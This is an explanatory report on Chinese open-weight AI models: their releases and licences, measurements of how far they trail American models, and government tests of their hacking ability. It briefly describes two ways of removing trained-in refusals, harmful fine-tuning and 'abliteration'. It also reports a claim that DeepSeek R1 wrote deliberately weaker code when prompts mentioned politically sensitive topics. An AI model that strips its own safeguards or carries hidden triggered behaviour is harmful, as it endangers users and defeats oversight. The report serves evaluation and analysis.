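# Chinese open-weight AI models: claims about their capability and safety, and how to assess them

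## What are Chinese open-weight models, and what is claimed about them?

Chinese open-weight models are AI systems that companies in China build and publish for anyone to download, run and alter. Most are large language models, programs that take in text (and increasingly images) and answer with text or computer code. The best-known developers are DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in Beijing, and the much larger internet companies Alibaba and Tencent. According to *China Focus* (2026), a July dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models.

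Developers, governments, rivals and journalists disagree about how capable these models are, how the companies made them and what harm results from releasing them. An outsider with enough computing power can settle some of these disputes by downloading a model and testing it. Settling others requires documents the companies have never released, so it matters exactly what a download contains.

### What a download contains

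A language model is a long calculation. The program turns the prompt into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg, describe them as "the internal settings that shape how a model responds". The weights start out random. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts every weight a little to improve the predictions. Nearly everything the trained model can do lies in the weights, so a copy of them is, for practical purposes, a copy of the model.

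DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, announced on 10 September 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026), is an example of such a release. It has 552 billion parameters and is a mixture-of-experts model, a network of many specialised parts, only a few of which process any given fragment of text. It uses 8 billion parameters when reading and 16 billion when writing. On Hugging Face, DeepSeek provides the weight files, a technical report and a licence, and a few commands are enough to start the model on one's own server. The files use eight bits per parameter, so they should total about 550 gigabytes. The largest Chinese models have five times as many parameters. Ordinary computers can't run those, and serious testing of even smaller models requires data-centre hardware. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, ran the downloaded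 weights on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

Developers of open-weight models usually don't release the training data, so outsiders can't check directly whether the training text included questions from public tests or output from another company's model. Developers also usually withhold records of which chips they used and for how long, how many training attempts failed, and what it all cost. A technical report may describe some of this, but it is the developer's own account. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 with a report and the key infrastructure behind the training, but Xinhua's list of the contents includes no training data. Open-weight releases also leave out any filtering and monitoring the developer runs around the model on its own servers.

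### Open-weight, open-source and closed

In software, "open source" means that developers publish the human-readable code anyone needs to rebuild the program. For a language model, the equivalent would be the training data and the code used to turn it into weights. The weights themselves are closer to a compiled program, since people can run, probe and modify them but can't reconstruct how they were made. Chinese companies and media nonetheless call these releases open-source. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, acknowledges that for AI models the term primarily refers to open weights.

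Open weights can also come with conditions. V4.1-Flash has the standard MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software with almost no restrictions. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, described in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Z.ai dropped the MIT licence with GLM-5.3 and now requires a security review from providers with revenue above $10 billion, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.

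Users of a closed model never get its weights. They use it through the developer's app or an API, which lets a program send requests to a model hosted by someone else, and the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw the service. Some models are available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. DeepSeek, for example, announced that from 14 September 2026 it would answer all API requests for its V4-Pro model with V4.1-Flash instead. Customers who depended on the API had no say in this, but anyone with a copy of V4-Pro's weights could keep running it. CAISI cautions that a developer's hosted version may also behave differently from the downloaded one, especially in tests of safeguards, so their test results can differ.

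### Changing a model, copying it and limiting it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour. A bank might fine-tune a downloaded model on its own documents. Someone else might fine-tune the same model on harmful requests paired with full answers, until it stops refusing them, and the developer would have no way of knowing. Developers also retrain their own models on a far larger scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training.

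Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Companies do this with their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. American companies allege that Chinese competitors have distilled their models without permission.

AI models can have safeguards at two levels. Model-level safeguards are refusals and other limits that the developer trains into the weights, so every copy includes them. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a host places around a model, and they don't come with a download of the weights. CAISI measured the capabilities of leading American models with the system-level safeguards off, and measured their safety with the protections that public users get. It also notes that users who run an open-weight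 model themselves can bypass the trained-in refusals, for instance by "abliteration", a technique that suppresses the internal signal behind a refusal.

### The main developers and models

The current wave began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people are in some way still living in that "DeepSeek shock". Releases have come quickly since. According to HeadTopics' summary of his work, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks these releases, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly two to six months.

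In 2026 Chinese developers began to release some models' weights days or weeks after launch, or not at all. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to The Wire China, and published the weights eleven days later. The gap was twelve days for K3.1 Pro and about two weeks for GLM-5.3. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, the first time it had done so for its top "Max" line, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. It did not release the weights of the successor, Qwen4-Max, according to Stan (2026), *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November and said it would release the weights once its safety measures were complete, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). MiniMax hopes to release the weights of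 its M4 within weeks, after internal and outside safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). The newest release in the table is a small Alibaba model of 4 December, reported in Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. The best Chinese model and the best Chinese open-weight model may therefore now be different systems, and a claim about one does not carry over to the other.

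Version names can also be ambiguous. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) dates the official V4 Pro to 13 August, but CAISI had already published results for a V4 Pro in July. DeepSeek also updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. The phone maker Xiaomi joined the field with its MiMo-V2.6 series, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026).

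The table gives the position in early December 2026. A dash marks a detail missing from the sources in that row.

| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Licence | Full weights published? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | — | — | Yes | HeadTopics |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | — | — | Yes | CAISI |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | — | Yes, 27 July | The Wire China; Xinhua |
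| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By July 2026; official version 13 August | — | — | Yes for the version tested in July; — for August's | CAISI; AsiaOne |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | — | Yes | *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Weights in August 2026 | — | Z.ai's own | Yes | Ding and Anderson; Xataka |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 552 billion (8 billion reading, 16 billion writing) | MIT | Yes | DeepSeek; DeepSeek |
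| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6 | September 2026 | — | — | Yes | SiliconANGLE |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Moonshot's own | Yes, 4 November | Metro Libre |
| Tencent Hy4 | Late 2026 | — | — | — | Ding and Anderson |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | 2.4 trillion (71 billion) | None (closed) | No | Stan; *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* |
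| Z.ai GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | About 750 billion | — | Promised, no date | Mynavi News; Xataka |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December 2026 | 2.74 trillion (66 billion) | — | Planned within weeks | Mediasat |
| Alibaba Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | 35 billion (3 billion), going by the name | — | Yes | Global Times |

### Who tests the models, and who gains from the answer

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Department of Commerce, so it works for a government that competes with China and restricts the sale of advanced chips to it. But CAISI publishes its settings and error margins, and it checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's own scores before relying on its copy of GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government and has tested Kimi K3. Britain has a smaller stake in the competition between American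 and Chinese companies, but it isn't neutral between the two countries.

Outside government, nonprofits such as Epoch AI also evaluate models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. These nonprofits don't sell models, but they have funders and were often already concerned about the risks of AI. Commercial benchmarkers such as Artificial Analysis rank models for paying customers and website visitors, and have reason to keep their rankings current. Artificial Analysis revises its index so often that Raschka, according to HeadTopics, kept using an early version to compare models across two years.

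The developers have the most obvious stake. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and CAISI notes that it was worth $65 billion by mid-July. MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48 percent the day after it unveiled M4. American developers sell closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and some also want policies that hold Chinese competitors back. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to keep as large a lead in AI as possible. It is unclear whether that interest would lead American developers to overstate or understate the American lead, since a narrow lead can be used to argue for tighter chip controls and a wide one as proof that the controls work.

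China's state news agency, Xinhua, presents open weights as help for poorer countries and the closed approach of Western companies as an oligopoly, though the government has also drafted export limits on some AI models. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they report. Journalists need news on launch day, when the developer's figures are often the only ones available. Bloomberg did state that it had not verified MiniMax's figures.

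A speaker's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, but statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Examples are MiniMax's admission that M4 lags well behind the best foreign models, and CAISI's finding that a Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight system in the world when it came out.

### Five kinds of claim

The most common claims are about how capable a model is compared with others. Moonshot AI claims that K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" in coding, knowledge and agentic work (tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps). Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

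Other claims concern what a model cost to make, which chips and data the company used, and whether it copied from a rival. Moonshot says its own architecture and training methods raised computing efficiency by 250 percent for Kimi K3 despite limited hardware. Xinhua reported this figure from the company's WeChat account.

Claims about safety practice describe what a developer did before releasing a model. For example, Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai did security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

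Some claims are about misuse. Researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike said in late 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

Finally, some claims concern hidden behaviour in the weights that ordinary use would not reveal. This might be a political slant or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the model to appear only on a particular trigger. In November 2025, for example, CrowdStrike claimed that DeepSeek R1 wrote less secure code when the request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet or the Uyghurs.

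## How far behind the leading American models are they?

Most independent measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. This capability lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a later model that performs about as well. People often confuse it with a gap in test scores, but a Chinese model can score within a few points of its American rival on an easy test and still be half a year behind.

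The simplest way to calculate the lag, used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), is to count the time from when a closed model first scored at least as high to the open-weight model's release. For instance, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach that level. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and this method doesn't estimate how long an open model would need to match it.

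### Putting every model on one scale

The subtraction needs one score per model. Averaging raw test results doesn't work well, because some tests are much harder than others and few models take all of them. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) got around this with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from exam research. IRT estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together: able students are those who solve hard questions, and hard questions are those that only able students solve. CAISI treated 35 models as the students and the tasks in 16 benchmarks as the questions, and let a computer find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. The formula is

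p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model solves the task half the time.

The scale is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this model the odds are e^(θ − δ). If you take the ratio of two AI models' odds on the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI converts that difference into points, as in chess Elo ratings, so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so a score of 800 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

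In May 2026, CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 percent of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 99 percent of the time, a difference few users would notice.

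Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, give or take 40, which means 11 to 18 times the odds. GPT-5.5's lead is therefore much larger than chance would explain. V4 Pro's lead over the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 with a margin of 46, could be due to chance.

The statistical model's main weakness is that it gives each AI model a single score for ability, as if a better model were better at everything. V4 Pro outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. But it scored 44 percent to Opus 4.6's 60 percent on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, and 46 percent to 63 percent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.6's overall lead of 199 points combines these results. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (hacking, software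 engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and different weights would produce a different gap.

### Turning points into months

To convert a gap in points into months, a tester finds an American model that performs at the Chinese model's level and compares their release dates. CAISI found that V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro eight and a half months later, on 24 April 2026. CAISI rounds this to about eight months.

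CAISI also plots scores against release dates and draws a straight line through each country's frontier models since OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model with built-in reasoning. CAISI explained in July that it counts a model as frontier if it beats every earlier model from its own country. The vertical distance between the two lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag in months.

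How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the leading models are improving. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the American frontier gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 a month. The gains were uneven, though. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 two and a half months later. A jump like that immediately puts Chinese models much further behind in points, but it doesn't change their lag in months, which depends only on American models they have already matched.

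*How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis by the team behind the coding benchmark WeirdML, distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed models that today's best open model has matched. The forward-looking lag is the time open models will need to match today's best closed model. Only the backward-looking lag can be known today, and every figure in months in this section measures it. If Chinese developers took a year to match GPT-5.5, the backward-looking lag would show the full delay only once they had matched it.

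Even the backward-looking lag is ambiguous when progress stalls. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 a score of 149.7 on 13 November. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 five days later, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 157.7 on 5 March 2026. A hypothetical open model released that same day in March with a score of 150 would be seven months behind if the lag is counted from GPT-5, or three and a half months behind if it is counted from the day Gemini 3 Pro passed that score. Both answers are defensible, and they differ by about as much as the published estimates differ from each other.

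### Results for general ability

The eight-month lag for V4 Pro is one of the longest in this series. Less than two months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI found similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Based on the release dates, GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months. CAISI's margin of error applies here too, and a different nearest match would change the figure by weeks.

Epoch AI makes a slightly different comparison, between the best open-weight models from any country and the best closed ones. In late May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index. Its previous figures, from October 2025, were three months and about 7 points.

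The WeirdML team's analysis, *How far behind are open models*, sets a series of thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, without combining the benchmarks into one score. It measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such measurements, the analysis estimates a lag of roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. The next section discusses why this difference is important for judging developers' own claims.

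The private figure may be somewhat too high, for three reasons. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through hosting companies other than the developer, and these companies' copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, and a company that enters more models is more likely to have one cross a threshold early by luck. Finally, Claude Opus 4.7, a closed American model, made most of the decisions about which measurements to include, though the researchers checked its work and overruled it in several cases.

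Two later results fall between these estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September 2026 open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. In late 2026, *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

### Results for hacking

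Governments have tested hacking ability more closely than anything else. UK AISI published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro in two ways.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each needing one skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and eight need an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

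UK AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break through step by step on its own. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released. UK AISI summarises all this as a lag of four to seven months, but V4 Pro's result on the range suggests a longer one.

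So the lag was longer on tasks that required many steps. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark takes this as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the developers of these open models, and the evidence doesn't establish his explanation. UK AISI can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. It also considers the ranges weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, because there are fewer ranges.

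These comparisons gave each model the same amount of text to read and write, but the cost differed. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs. More runs would help on tasks that a model sometimes solves, but might not help with a step it never gets past.

The newest Chinese model in the government tests was Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot published the weights. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six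 and seven. The range has no defenders, security software or penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access.

The other half of the test was ExploitBench, in which a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

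The joint assessment didn't convert these results into months, but we can estimate a rough lower limit. CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 40.7 percent on ExploitBench, and OpenAI released that model twelve weeks before K3. K3 scored lower in the joint assessment, so it was more than twelve weeks behind on this benchmark. The comparison is only approximate because the two scores come from different reports. GLM-5.2, which appears in both, scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint one.

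By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had become the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch put it six to seven months behind closed models.

### The measurements side by side

The table lists the results in order of publication. An asterisk marks a gap calculated from the models' release dates, because the testers named only the American model that came closest.

| Published | Tester | Model tested | Tasks | Compared with | Result |
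|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open models | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best models overall | 3 months |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five domains | Publicly released American models | About 8 months |
| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Best open models | 17 benchmarks | Best closed models | 8–10 months (private tests), 4–6 (public tests) |
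| 29 May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best closed models | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | Closed models | 3.4 months |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, overall | American models | Like GPT-5.2, about 6 months* |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | American models | Like Opus 4.6, about 4 months* |
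| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Closed models | 4 and 5 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Multi-step attack range | Closed models | Just under 7 months |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Attack range | Most capable American models | Step 17 against 28.5 of 32 |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | Most capable American models | Code execution on 0 against 20 of 41 |
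| 23 September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models | Furniture assembly photos | Closed models | About 7 months |
| 16 October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index | Closed models | 6–7 months |
| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models | Dozens of tests | American models | 6.5 months |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the choice of tasks. In the same CAISI report, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Both figures can be right, because a developer can put more effort into one skill than another.

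Tests that nearly every strong model passes also hide differences between the leaders. On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5 and 98.6 percent and beat Claude Opus 4.8 on two of them. On PortBench, where no model came close to a perfect score, GLM-5.2 got 41.7 percent, Opus 4.8 got 60.7 and GPT-5.5 got 78.0. CAISI's results from November 2025 were similar. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1 to 91.8, but far lower on the hacking test Cybench, 40.0 to 73.5. Someone who wants to argue that China has caught up, or that it hasn't, can usually find a test result that supports the claim.

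Estimates also differ because they count different American models. CAISI's May comparison used only publicly released models. The July report also included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, well above GPT-5.5's 40.7. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, and a lag measured between release dates leaves out that time. K3's lag is eleven days longer if measured to the day its weights came out rather than to its launch.

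The difference between the best open model and the best Chinese model has mattered less so far. When *How far behind are open models* repeated its calculation with only Chinese models, the results were nearly the same back to July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was a strong open competitor. The difference may matter more now that Qwen4-Max is closed.

Some of the differences are within the margin of error. CAISI's estimate of K3's overall hacking ability has an especially wide interval because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than these intervals imply. Nearly all of Epoch's intervals extend further upward than downward, which suggests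 that the scores share some error, and an error that shifts every score together doesn't change their order. Still, the difference between a three-month lag and a four-month lag is too small to read much into.

### Is the gap narrowing?

The gap has narrowed most clearly in hacking, at least up to June 2026. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those it tested in 2026. The ranges overlap, and the 2026 figure depends on only two models. More importantly, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro caught up with American models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. UK AISI says it can't predict from this result whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly. In October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.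 That figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, but it doesn't suggest that the gap kept shrinking either.

The lag in general ability, measured in months, has not narrowed steadily. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses results from WeirdML. DeepSeek R1 then followed o1-preview after only four months. The later analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that the gap was smallest then, in January 2025, and has grown since. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four, too small a change to count as a trend. CAISI's estimate fell from about eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, but the two models come from different companies and were released less than two months apart.

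News reports of a closing gap usually refer to scores. In October 2026, Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, found that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure came from LiveBench, a public ranking on which DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. DeepSeek has made real progress, but a 3 percent gap in scores can't be converted into months without knowing when American models first reached 81.1. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

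The measured gap can also widen within weeks. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, on kv.by, reported that open models were about to cut their deficit from 12 points to 3. By late November, the same ranking had K3.1 Pro at 47 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, which presumably explains K3.1 Pro's eight-point drop. These two sets of scores aren't enough to tell how much of the new 18-point gap comes from the change in method and how much from Anthropic's progress.

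Qian is right that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on Epoch's index, but a lag of about four months is hard to describe as "nowhere close to catching up", as she does. Chinese developers have been improving at roughly the same pace as American ones while remaining some months behind. Between the releases of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a month apart, the best Chinese result on UK AISI's simulated company network rose from step 11 to step 17. By then, the leading American models were averaging 28.5 steps.

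## Why do developers, journalists and government testers report different results?

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro with a technical report that put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. A week later, CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The results differ mostly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. When CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, it got the same result, and nothing in its evaluation suggests that DeepSeek invented its scores.

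### DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's

The table shows CAISI's scores, in percent, for V4 Pro and three American models. The tests with the widest gaps between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 come first. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the first test from a subset of the tasks, and technical problems spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Public? | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
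|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | No | 46 | — | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | Yes | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | Yes | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
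| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | Yes | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | Yes | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics | Yes | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |

V4 Pro scores higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and the mathematics tests but 14 to 17 points lower on the tests in the top three rows, so the choice of tests alone can change which model looks better.

CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. Its chart illustrating the disagreement is less neutral, because one half shows the tests DeepSeek reported and the other shows only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro falls behind. But CAISI's eight-month estimate also counts the tests on which V4 Pro kept up.

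Some of these tests are also too easy to separate strong models, a problem known as saturation. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the science test GPQA Diamond and by 34 points on PortBench. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 got 96 percent of the questions right and V4 Pro got 90 percent. GPT-5.5 therefore had 24 right answers for each wrong one and V4 Pro had 9, a ratio of 2.7. The same calculation gives a ratio of roughly 4.5 for PortBench, which can't be exact because PortBench gives partial credit. The gap between the models is still smaller on GPQA Diamond than on PortBench, but the difference is much less than it looks in percentage points.

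Saturation can't explain the contrast between the two software tests. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81, both well short of the ceiling, and GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem were only 1.5 times V4 Pro's. One possible reason for the contrast is contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions or answers. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from software projects on GitHub, such as Django, where the programmers' repairs are often public. A model trained on those repairs may have partly memorized the answers. Nobody outside CAISI has the PortBench tasks, so no developer can have trained on them.

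Contamination would fit the WeirdML team's finding that the lag is roughly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. A developer who reports only public tests can therefore make the lag look much shorter, even if every score is accurate. But contamination helps American models too, so the lag would look shorter on public tests only if Chinese models gained more from it or their developers tuned them harder for well-known tests. Outsiders can't check either explanation without the training data.

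CAISI's table also contains evidence against contamination as the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scores almost the same as V4 Pro, with 73 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 41 percent on PortBench. If contamination explains V4 Pro's scores, it probably explains GPT-5.4 mini's too. The widest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public. Long, difficult tasks may separate these models better than easier ones do, whether or not the models were trained on the questions.

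### Z.ai's claim about coding

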